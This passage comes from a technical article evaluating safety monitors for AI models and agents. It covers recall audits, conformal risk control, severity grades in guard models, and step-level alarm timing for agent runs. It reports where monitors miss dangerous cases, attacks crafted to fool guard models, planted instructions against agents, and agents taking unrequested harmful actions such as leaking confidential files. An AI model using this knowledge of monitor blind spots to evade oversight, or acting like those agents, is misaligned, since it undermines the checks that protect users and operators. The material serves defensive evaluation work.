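3. A regression model converts these seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.
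4. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The team tested this on 468 training checkpoints, using data that the regression model had never seen. The monitor missed four of the 217 checkpoints whose measured rate was above 6% (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). Because the checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, the confidence intervals are wider than they would be for independent checkpoints, at 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

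Recording a rate also shows how serious the misses are. In a further experiment, the monitor missed six dangerous copies whose true rates of misaligned answers were between 6.1% and 8.3%. With an all-or-nothing label, these misses would count the same as missing a copy that gives misaligned answers 30% of the time.

The predicted rates were less reliable when the training method changed. The team calibrated the monitor on models trained by adjusting a small number of added weights, then applied it to models whose weights had all been retrained. The monitor still ranked the copies well, with an AUROC of 92% to 93%, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the same cut-off. On a larger model, Qwen 14B, two of the three regression methods missed almost every dangerous copy until the team recalibrated them. A predicted rate of 6% is evidently reliable only under conditions close to those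 used for calibration.

Nghiem and colleagues' main results compare different features and regression methods. They don't compare predicting the rate with training a classifier directly on "dangerous" and "safe" labels, so they don't show that predicting the rate improves the alarms.

#### Is a number only a proxy?

Zimmermann and colleagues object that loss prediction relies on "proxy regression" instead of predicting the dangerous event, a missed person. The polyp example supports this objection, because a model can have a low loss and still miss something important. The objection is much weaker against an expected miss count, which estimates how many people the model misses.

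A monitor trained on binary labels may still be better at detecting whether any person was missed. A monitor trained on counts is also trained to distinguish 11 misses from 12, which makes no difference if the machine stops for a single miss. Nobody appears to have trained the same detector monitor on each type of label and compared how many people were missed in the images it accepted.

### Limiting the expected fraction missed

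Designers can limit average misses without a monitor that counts. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of the method for limiting false alarms and misses described earlier, works with any loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise as the threshold rises. For a camera monitor, a suitable loss is the fraction of people in an image whom neither the detector nor an alarm catches:

1. The designers collect *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
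2. For each possible threshold, they give an image a loss of 0 if it sets off the alarm or contains no people. Otherwise, its loss is the number of missed people divided by the number present.
3. They add up the losses and keep only the thresholds for which (total loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the chosen limit.
4. Of these, they use the highest, which raises the fewest alarms.

The added 1 represents a hypothetical future image in which the detector misses everyone and the monitor stays silent. With 1,000 images and a limit of 5%, the losses can total at most 49, for example from 49 accepted images in which the detector missed everyone, or 98 in which it missed half of them.

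Under the same exchangeability assumption, the average loss on a new image will be within the limit, but a poor monitor will have to raise many more alarms to meet it.

The guarantee is easy to misread because the average covers all images, including flagged ones, which count as zero loss. If the monitor flags half of the images, the average fraction missed in the accepted ones could be 10%, twice the limit. The average also gives each image equal weight, however many people it contains. Suppose the detector finds the only person in each of nine images but misses all ten people in a tenth image. The average fraction missed is 10%, but the detector has missed ten of the 19 people, or 53%.

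Controlling the number of missed people instead of the fraction solves the weighting problem but needs more data. The added 1 is replaced by the largest number of people the detector could miss in one image. With 1,000 calibration images, a limit of 0.1 missed people per image and at most 20 people in any image, the calibration set can contain up to 80 unflagged misses. If an image could contain as many as 100 people, the calibration set could not contain any unflagged misses.

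The same procedure can control a tail measure. The designers set the loss to 1 if the monitor accepts an image in which the detector missed at least five people, and to 0 otherwise. This limits how often the monitor accepts a large failure but does not count smaller ones, so the designers may want to set a separate limit on the average.

### Auditing the cases that raised no alarm

Conditions change once a calibrated monitor is in use, so the operator also has to look for misses among the cases it accepts. The basic method is to have people label a random sample of these cases and scale up the result. If reviewers label 400 of 10,000 accepted images and find 60 missed people, the estimate for all 10,000 images is 1,500 missed people.

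The precision of this estimate depends on how many images the missed people were in. If the 60 missed people were in 60 different images, the 95% confidence interval is about 1,150 to 1,850. If they were in three images with 20 missed in each, the interval is about 300 to 4,400, because the estimate then depends on only three failures. An audit report should therefore include the number of affected images as well as the number of missed people.

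A simple audit is almost useless for estimating how many rare failures a monitor misses. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, the lower threshold caught 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. The other ten were among about 990,000 conversations that raised no alarm. A sample of 3,000 of these would almost certainly contain none of the ten. The operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 of these conversations is unsafe. The monitor could therefore have missed up to 990 unsafe conversations, which would make its recall as low as 8%. To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 130,000 of these conversations without finding a failure, but a sample that large would probably contain at least one.

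Operators can find more missed failures with the same effort by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. If reviewers read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, each failure they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second. They can't skip the low-scoring group, because an attack that evades the monitor will be in it. But a single failure found there adds 1,000 to the estimate, so the uncertainty remains large.

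*Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) applied an early version of this idea to detectors. People examined samples of the image patches in which the detector had reported nothing, several at a time, until they had found a fixed number of objects. Multiplying the share of sampled patches that contained an object by the total number of patches in which the detector had reported nothing estimates the number of missed objects. Fixing the number of finds instead of the sample size keeps the relative error roughly constant, at about 30% for ten finds and 10% for 100, but nobody knows in advance how long the audit will take.

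#### Repeating the audit

Audits have to continue for as long as the monitor is in use, and repeated testing makes a false warning more likely. If an operator tests every week, with a 5% chance of a false warning each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a statistics library, describes a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false warning below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks. The test averages over the whole history, so a long good period can delay detection of a recent decline. Using only recent batches makes it respond faster.

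The library can also combine a few human labels with many cheap automatic ones. Suppose reviewers judge 2% of 500 accepted conversations to be unsafe. A language model judges 3% of the same 500 to be unsafe, and 4% of another 50,000. The simplest form of the estimate is

2% + (4% − 3%) = 3%.

The language model's mistakes largely cancel out because they affect both of its percentages. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. However, the correction depends on the human labels, and if the 500 conversations contain no failures, they provide very little evidence about which kinds of failure the model misses.

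### Measuring what the monitor changes

Counting misses is one way to measure the harm that remains when a monitor is in use. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures. Safety Gain is the harm that the monitor prevents, Residual Hazard is the harm that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful operation lost to alarms. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total harm without a monitor.

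If every case is simply right or wrong, the measures are familiar rates multiplied by how common each kind of case is:

- Safety Gain = base rate × recall
- Residual Hazard = base rate × miss rate
- Availability Cost = (1 − base rate) × FPR

The designers can also define harm as the number of missed people. Residual Hazard is then the average number of missed people per image who get past the monitor. In the 300-image example, the any-miss ranking leaves a Residual Hazard of 0.03 if harm is measured in unsafe images, or 0.67 if it is measured in missed people. The count ranking leaves 0.17 by either measure.

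#### When fewer errors don't mean fewer accidents

Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how much the definition of harm matters. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the simulated car braked if its detector found the pedestrian in its path. A monitor also stopped the car if the image had unusually low contrast or the detector's bounding boxes changed implausibly between frames. The team ran 53 simulations with different image faults and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

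| What counts as harm | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame with any detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors when measured frame by frame, with little downside. But it prevented only about four of the eight collisions, and it cut the car's driving time by 80 percentage points. Part of that loss came from the simulation's rules. The car never restarted after an emergency stop, so a single false alarm ended the drive. Counting the missed people in each frame wouldn't fix the mismatch between the frame and collision results, because the harm depends on when the misses happen and what the car does next.

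A false alarm can even cause harm. In a second test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It caught about 80% of the unsafe sites but removed only about a third of the hazard, measured at the site where the drone finally landed. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone cut its motors and parachuted down wherever it was, which could be worse than landing at a site the monitor had wrongly rejected.

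#### Finding a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the simple right-or-wrong version to evaluate monitors for a detector that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box. Each of the 2,212 synthetic test images contains exactly one runway, so the detector can miss at most one per image, and counting misses would add little to the any-miss label.

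One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range, another looked for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and a third looked for unusual patterns in the detector's internal features. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images rejected | Accepted images that are wrong |
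|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Detector's features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the Residual Hazard, but mostly because they reject so many images. Rejecting 40.8% of images at random would have produced a Safety Gain of 8.2%, not far below the actual 9.7%. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the three monitors accept, compared with 20.2% without a monitor. Only the monitor that uses the detector's features does clearly better than rejecting the same number of images at random. The position check has a separate justification, because it enforces limits on where the system may operate even when the detector is right.

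The same problem is more extreme on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths each, and in five of these 15 tests the monitor for unusual images rejected every image. Its Residual Hazard was therefore zero, but the pilot would have had no runway detection. The paper concludes that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

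## Do severity grades work better than safe and unsafe?

A count of failures treats a rude remark and a working bomb recipe as one failure each. A severity grade, an ordered label such as "mild", "serious" or "grave", records the difference. Operators with different policies can then use the same monitor. A homework helper for children can raise an alarm at "mild", and a site for crime writers only at "serious". With a safe/unsafe label, operators can't set how severe a case must be to raise an alarm, because moving the threshold changes only the confidence required.

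Grades also let designers set a separate threshold for rare, grave harms. Suppose the monitor outputs a probability for each grade, and the designers have estimated how much harm each grade does compared with a false alarm. If an alarm prevents all the harm and always costs the same, it is worthwhile when

(*p*_mild × harm_mild) + (*p*_serious × harm_serious) + (*p*_grave × harm_grave) > cost of an alarm.

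| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mild harm (harm of 1) | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of grave harm (harm of 1,000) | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of any harm | 60% | 1% |
| Expected harm | 0.6 | 10 |

If raising an alarm counts as a harm of 5 on this scale, the monitor should flag B and let A through. A monitor that scores only the chance of any harm can't do this, because every threshold that flags B also flags A.

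Claude Code's classifier cannot approve sending secrets to an outside server, which is a simple version of a separate threshold. Anthropic calls such rules "hard denies", and organisations can add their own.

There is some evidence that guards handle grave categories better. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took unsafe examples that guard models had caught and added text designed to fool the models. In examples based on the EU AI Act, these attacks worked less often for practices the law bans than for those it regulates less strictly. But legal status is only a rough guide to the severity of a particular case, and operators should still measure recall separately for each grade.

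### Severity is different from confidence

A monitor can assign a high probability to a message being mildly offensive, or a lower probability to a message being extremely dangerous. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filters for Google's Gemini models give each response separate probability and severity scores in each of four categories, such as harassment and dangerous content. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high.

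The operator chooses a level and one of two methods. The "probability" method uses only the probability score. The "severity" method uses both scores and blocks a response if either reaches the chosen level, so Google offers no method based on severity alone.

In one of the documentation's examples, a response scores 0.95 (high) for probability and 0.43 (medium) for severity on dangerous content. Both methods would block it even at the most permissive blocking level, which requires a "high" score. Under the "severity" method, a high severity score can cause a block but a low one can't prevent it, so an operator can't set the filter to allow mild content with a high probability score.

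Some customers can turn off automatic blocking, keep the scores and write their own rule. A rule that multiplies the two scores would be a poor choice unless severity is proportional to harm. A response with a severity of 0.9 may be a thousand times as harmful as one with 0.3, but multiplication would give it only three times the weight.

### A category between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models in the earlier tests, has a third label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team, defines this as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or may be judged differently in different applications. In strict mode the operator treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

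People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the team created the category in these steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, they trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples had made a model more lenient about borderline cases.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half that it hadn't trained on. If the two disagreed about an example, it became "controversial".
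4. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reduce the remaining labelling errors.

This method finds examples that are hard to classify, whatever their severity, although the report calls the three labels severity levels. For example, it could label an ambiguous question about nerve agents "controversial" and a plain insult "unsafe".

Switching between modes changes F1 substantially. The table gives F1 for the largest version on English prompts, with averages calculated from the reported scores.

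| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Average of all seven test sets | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The test sets evidently draw the line in different places, and one guard can match several of them. But the report's headline average of 90.0% uses whichever mode did better on each test set. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages slightly less than the 87.0% that a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, scored with a single setting. An operator who knows its own policy can fairly choose a mode in advance. The rivals might also have improved with a different threshold for each test set, as two guards did when Tasawong and colleagues lowered the guards' thresholds to about 0.1.

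### How reliable are the grades?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, built a dataset of 1.5 million images, requests about images, and responses, each graded on a five-level scale. For requests and responses, the grades come from three existing guards, including Qwen3Guard. If all three agree, the item is graded "safe core" or "unsafe core". If they disagree, it gets one of the three levels in between, which the team ordered by how often similar items were unsafe in other labelled data. These grades therefore mix severity with doubt, much as the "controversial" label does.

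Three people then compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called them equal.

| Grades of the two items | Same order as the grades | Equally risky | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| At least two levels apart | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

When two items had the same grade, people called them equally risky 67.6% of the time. The grades are therefore a fair guide to large differences in risk but a weak guide to small ones. Each person seems to have judged a different set of 500 pairs, so we can't tell whether people disagreed with the grades because the grades were wrong or because opinions differ from person to person.

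In another test, five people graded 600 items. The dataset's grade matched their most common answer for 52.5% of the items and was within one level of it for 83.8%. A guard trained on the dataset agreed with them more often, matching their most common answer for 59.8% of the items and coming within one level for 91.7%, perhaps because training averaged out some of the dataset's errors.

The guard also gives a risk score from 0 to 100. When two items scored less than five points apart, people agreed with the guard's ranking only 34.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for gaps of 15 to 30 points. Moving a threshold from 60 to 63 is therefore unlikely to separate worse cases from milder ones.

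Wang and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that grades improve a monitor. They trained models of three sizes on either two labels or five and tested them on 11 safe/unsafe tasks. Switching to five labels raised F1 more than any of their other changes to training or scoring. But the five labels also indicate which training examples are doubtful, and that information, rather than severity, may explain the gain. F1 on safe/unsafe tasks doesn't measure whether a monitor misses fewer severe cases.

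### The cost of more categories

Each additional grade or category leaves fewer training examples for the others, unless the designers collect more. Seo, Lee and colleagues (*Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, 2025) trained small language models to sort medical chatbot users' questions into 8 or 21 categories. They tested the 21 categories twice, once with as many examples per category as the 8-category set and once with about as many in total. The table shows the average results of five models.

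| Categories | Examples per category | Total examples | Accuracy | F1, averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| 21 | 200 | 4,200 | 73.9% | 66.2% |
| 21 | about 75 | about 1,600 | 64.9% | 58.7% |

The first two rows show the effect of more categories, and the last two show the effect of fewer examples in each. Adding categories lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and cutting the examples lowered it by another 9.0. F1, which gives every category equal weight, fell by 9.6 and 7.5 points respectively, so which effect is larger depends on the measure. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the 8 categories are a subset of the 21 and the larger task therefore also includes different questions.

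In a second experiment, Seo and colleagues trained models with either one "toxic" category or nine subtypes of hate speech. They merged the nine before scoring, so both versions were scored on the same categories. On average, the subtypes raised accuracy on toxic questions from 90% to 95%, but lowered it on all other questions from 83% to 74%. Seo and colleagues attribute the drop to the needless detail. But the version with subtypes had 900 toxic training examples instead of 100, which alone could have made the models answer "toxic" too often.

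These categories have no order, so the problem may be smaller for severity grades than the results suggest. Confusing "serious" with "grave" may do little damage, whereas confusing a drug question with a suicide threat could be disastrous. Even so, a new grade is worth adding only if the operator would respond to it differently. The top grade usually justifies a different response, but it has the fewest real examples.

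### Prompt-specific rubrics

Some disagreement about labels comes from vague instructions. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric for each of 3,489 test prompts. Each rubric lists the harms a response to that prompt could cause (4.5 on average) and exemptions such as refusals or general discussion. A judge model labels a response unsafe if it causes any of the listed harms and no exemption applies.

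The table shows how often three judge models agreed with people on 236 responses.

| Judge | General safety instructions | Detailed policy for the type of harm | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

For Hy3, the rubrics raised agreement from 206 responses to 225. The detailed policies made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from tailoring the criteria to the prompt. The rubrics also made the judges more consistent with each other. Any two agreed on 93% to 95% of responses, compared with 80% to 91% under the general instructions.

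The final verdict is still safe or unsafe, so this result supports clearer criteria rather than severity grades. The list of harms does add detail, though. For a prompt about inhaling gas from whipped-cream canisters, one model's response described the pleasant sensations with too little warning, while another's also explained how to make the gas and where to get it. Both responses were labeled "unsafe", but the first had two listed harms and the second had four. Still, the number of harms is a poor measure of severity, because one harm can be worse than the rest combined.

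Rubrics are also easier to use in tests than in live monitoring. Li and colleagues could prepare a rubric for every prompt in advance, but a live monitor would need a new one for each unfamiliar request, and the rubrics are about 4,000 characters long on average.

### Grading coding sessions from 0 to 10

Anthropic used severity grades in its comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, mentioned earlier. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each one on two scales. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured harm, with these reference points:

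- **0:** an action on the user's own machine that is fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- **7:** damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database.
- **10:** irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The earlier figures, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, are the shares of flagged sessions with an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The separate scales matter because the user may want database rows deleted. Codex's permission checker, by contrast, sometimes approved an unauthorised action because it rated the risk as moderate.

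Grades also let Anthropic check whether the result depended on the cut-off, whereas a single safe/unsafe label would have allowed only one comparison. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested. However, Anthropic gives no figures on how well the model's grades match human grades.

The two percentages are not rates of harm among all sessions, because they depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has a million sessions:

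| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with such harm | 63 | 72 |

In this invented example, auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This would happen whenever the safety systems flagged more than about 2.6 times as large a share of auto mode sessions as of sessions in the other mode. They might do so if, for example, they flagged sessions for a blocked command even when nothing harmful had happened. If they flagged equal shares, the comparison would hold for harm in flagged sessions but would still leave out harm in unflagged ones. Anthropic doesn't report the shares, so we can't tell from its percentages how often either mode leads to serious harm.

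### Which missed objects are dangerous?

When a detector misses an object, the severity depends on where the object is and how it is moving. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested a monitor that uses fuzzy rules (if-then rules with gradual boundaries) to predict misses from the weather, time of day, road type and image quality. They scored it once counting any missed object as a failure, and once counting only misses that could make the car hit a stopped car ahead.

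| | Any missed object | Miss that could cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a failure | 41% | 0.5% |
| Images with a failure that the monitor flagged | 1.75% | 0% |
| Images flagged needlessly | 1.4% | 3.2% |

The monitor flagged only about 3% of images and none of the dangerous misses. The paper concludes that the monitor can improve safety without making the detector much less available. But it did not improve safety on the second measure, and the detector stayed available because the monitor rarely raised an alarm. One alternative, a neural network, caught most of the dangerous misses but needlessly flagged 77% of images.

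The test is too small to support strong conclusions about either monitor. The 0.5% is about 11 of roughly 2,300 images, so a monitor that flagged 3% of images at random would probably have caught none of them either. The more relevant label made failures about 80 times rarer, so designers who switch to such a label will need far more test data.

Even this stricter label only approximates a collision, because it counts a miss in a single image. By the paper's calculation, the car loses track of an object only after nine misses in a row and crashes only after five more.

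#### Weighting every object

Instead of dividing misses into dangerous and harmless, designers can give each object a weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, proposed an early version based on three quantities: the object's distance from the car, how close it will come if neither changes course, and how soon that will happen. Each gets a score of

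1 − (value / limit)²,

or zero if the value is beyond the limit. An object that is moving away scores zero on the last two. The combined weight is

1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-approach score) × (1 − time score).

In one example, two cars are 30 metres away, and the limits are 40 metres for distance, 10 metres for closest approach and 10 seconds for time. One car is approaching and will pass within two metres in three seconds, so it scores 0.44 for distance, 0.96 for closest approach and 0.91 for time, and its weight is almost 1. The other is driving away and has a weight of 0.44. A detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 50%. Safety-weighted recall is the share of the total weight that the detector finds, which is about 70% if it finds the approaching car and 30% if it finds the other.

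The same weights would work for a monitor. Multiplying each object's chance of being missed by its weight and adding up the results gives the expected miss count, weighted by hazard.

### Who decides how much each harm counts?

Weights depend on judgements that people can dispute, even though the resulting score looks like a measurement. If the distance limit in the example is 25 metres instead of 40, the departing car's weight falls to zero, and missing it no longer affects the score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, 567 combinations gave a different ranking from the standard measure, and the number rose to 1,425 when a detection could be up to four metres off. A developer could search the combinations for one that favours its own product.

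The usual reply is that a safe/unsafe label also has weights, but they are implicit, so using one doesn't avoid judgements about severity. The any-miss label gives the same weight to a pedestrian in the car's path and one behind a fence. A label that starts at grade 7 gives zero weight to everything graded 6, and gives the same weight to a leak of all a company's code and the deletion of some database rows.

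That reply is right about the judgements, but manipulation is still a risk, because a developer can choose a flattering result more easily with three adjustable limits than with a single yes-or-no definition. Designers can reduce this risk by fixing the weights before testing and checking whether reasonable alternatives change the conclusion. They should also publish the number of misses at each grade, so that an operator who disagrees with the weights can apply different ones.

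## Can a monitor show where the failure is?

A count or grade describes how bad a case is, but whoever responds to the alarm still has to find the failure. Localisation means identifying the step, passage, object or image region that failed, so that the response can be narrower. If an alarm identifies one action, the software can block that action and leave the rest of the session running. A car can likewise ignore some missed detections if its monitor locates them. In their test with a stopped car ahead, Salvi and colleagues count a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region of the image.

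Localisation also speeds up review, since a person checking a session of 200 actions can start at the suspicious one. And it can show whether the monitor flagged a session for the right reason. Suppose an agent deletes a live database at step 40, but the monitor flags the session because of a harmless joke at step 2. Under an all-or-nothing label, this still counts as a correct alarm.

### Which step is the first harmful one?

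In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but the link exposes confidential data. They define the first hazard step as the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if it ran. Here, that step is creating the link.

DreamGuard is a monitor that checks each action before it runs. To measure its timing, the team needed the first hazard step for every unsafe run (the record of an agent's actions on one task) in four benchmarks, most of which label only whole runs. Where reliable step labels were missing, GPT-5.1 proposed them, two people reviewed them independently, and the team settled any disagreements. The reviewers followed three rules:

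- The step must lead to a concrete hazard. An action that is merely sensitive or looks unsafe doesn't count.
- It must be the earliest action that crosses the line by itself, given the evidence in the record.
- If the record doesn't show clearly where this happened, the run keeps its "unsafe" label but is left out of the timing results.

The last rule avoids made-up boundaries, but it limits the timing results to failures with a clear starting point. Suppose 20 of 100 unsafe runs have no clear starting point, and a monitor catches 60 of the other 80 in time. The reported figure would be 75%, while the share caught in time across all 100 runs could be anything from 60% to 80%.

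For training, DreamGuard also treats the last few steps before the hazard as risky. The target for its long-range risk score, *k* steps before the first hazard, is

exp(−(*k* − 1)/1.5) for *k* = 1, 2 or 3,

and zero for earlier steps. The targets are therefore 1, 0.51 and 0.26, so the monitor learns to expect risk to build up over several steps.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026) uses a different rule and labels only the steps that carry out an attack as harmful. Every step of a malicious task may contribute to the attack, but labelling them all harmful would confuse the intent of the task with the harm each action does. Labelling the preparation harmless, however, would understate its risk. The paper tests separately whether a monitor can predict harmful steps that are still to come.

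*BraveGuard* (2026) labels only whole runs, because the safety of an action may depend on earlier file access or later network activity. Earlier events are a good reason to give the monitor the full history, but a step label can also be based on that history. Later events are harder to handle, because a monitor that must classify an action before it runs can't use them.

### Did the alarm come in time?

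An alarm after the harm may help with the clean-up, but it prevents nothing. Timely recall is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor raises an alarm while someone can still prevent the harm. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, measure it by marking three points in each unsafe run:

- the signal, when the risk first becomes visible;
- the boundary, when the agent takes an action that breaks the rules;
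- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm.

The paper's own monitor, StepSafe, is trained to let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at the boundary or later. The monitor judges each action before the action runs, so an alarm is timely if it comes at or before the last preventable step. The table gives results for five of the 14 monitors compared in the paper.

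| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 24.4% | 51.3% |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 65.3% |

Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs at some point, but about 44% of those alarms came too late. Ordinary recall doesn't separate late alarms from timely ones. For 12 of the 14 monitors, ordinary and timely recall differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, so late alarms were not a general problem. Qwen3Guard also flagged a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones. It was built to judge conversation text, so its results are better evidence against using such a guard on agents than of how late monitors' alarms usually are.

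ShieldAgent, by contrast, flags nearly all unsafe runs in time, but its false positive rate (FPR) is 65.3%. Even StepSafe-8B flags far too many safe runs to be useful when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 0.3% of StepSafe-8B's alarms would be correct.

The timing of the first alarm is also useful. The smaller StepSafe-4B raised its first alarm at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step earlier in 29.4%, and at least two steps earlier in 19.5%. Some of the alarms in that last group may be real early warnings, but others may be false alarms that happened to fall in an unsafe run.

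DreamGuard's measure is stricter because it counts only alarms that come before the first hazard step. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs, but only 34.8% before the hazard step. The other alarms may still have been in time, since an alarm at the hazard step can block the action. DreamGuard's 34.8% and StepSafe's 78.3% aren't directly comparable because they come from different measures.

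DreamGuard's best result is 96.3%, on SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up gradually. That figure matches 26 of 27 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 99.9%. A monitor can also score well on the stricter measure by raising too many alarms. Without its first stage of training, DreamGuard flagged 63.0% of the unsafe ASSE-Security runs before the hazard step, but it also flagged 92.0% of the safe runs. The full version flagged 9.8% of the safe runs.

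Any measure of timing depends on the step labels. For StepSafe, a version of GPT-5.6 marked the three points and another model checked them. Gu and colleagues argue that the harm steps are not marked too early, because if they were, timely recall would be well below ordinary recall. This check can't detect harm steps marked too late, which would make some late alarms count as timely. The same labelling procedure produced StepSafe's training data, so the monitor's good timing may partly come from learning how the labelling model tends to place the labels.

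### Making step labels in bulk

Finding the faulty step in a finished run takes work. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, avoid the search by choosing the faulty step before they generate the run. Their data generator, StepGen, uses a language model in these steps:

1. It plans a task in which one chosen action is unsafe.
2. It writes the run, including simulated results from the agent's tools.
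3. It keeps everything before the unsafe action and writes two safe endings. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, the agent recognises the risk and finishes the task in a safe way.
4. It writes a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that a monitor doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as a sign of danger.
5. It labels every action, and automatic checks discard faulty groups of runs.

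In one batch, the checks kept 1,630 of 5,250 groups, or 31.0%. Most of the rejected groups failed a review in which a language model judged, among other things, whether the planned action was really the unsafe one.

The best feature of this method is that the safe and unsafe versions are identical up to the chosen step, so the monitor can't tell them apart by topic or by the user's request.

To measure the benefit of labels for unfinished runs, the team trained the same model on equal numbers of examples with and without them. The labels raised average accuracy on whole runs from 80.4% to 83.8%, and F1 from 82.0% to 83.4%. The gain is modest, but step labels should help most on single actions. The next table compares F1 on whole runs and single actions for three models of the same size. AgentDoG is a monitor trained on whole runs, and both monitors started from Qwen3-4B.

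| | F1, whole runs | F1, single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without monitor training | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| AgentDoG | 77.8% | 61.1% |
| StepGuard | 83.3% | 84.1% |

Training on whole runs made AgentDoG better at judging whole runs and worse at judging single actions. AgentDoG and StepGuard also differ in their training data and methods, so step labels may not explain all of StepGuard's advantage.

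StepGuard also distinguishes an attack on the agent from a failure by the agent, because it reports whether a run contains a source of risk separately from its safety verdict. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that AgentDoG's labels put a run in which the agent resisted a planted instruction in the same "safe" class as a run with no attack. The distinction remains difficult in practice. On 100 hand-checked runs, including 25 in which the agent faced an attack but did nothing unsafe, StepGuard caught 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones.

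Step-by-step feedback can make a monitor worse. Gu and colleagues trained one version of their monitor with a single reward for each run, and it failed to prevent 31.5% of harms. A version with a separate reward for each step, averaged in the standard way, failed to prevent 34.8%. They think the routine, safe steps that make up most of the data dominated the training. When they compared only answers to the same step and gave safe and unsafe steps equal weight, the figure fell to 26.4%. But this version flagged 29.9% of safe runs, compared with 26.6% for the version with one reward per run.

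### A correct alarm for the wrong reason

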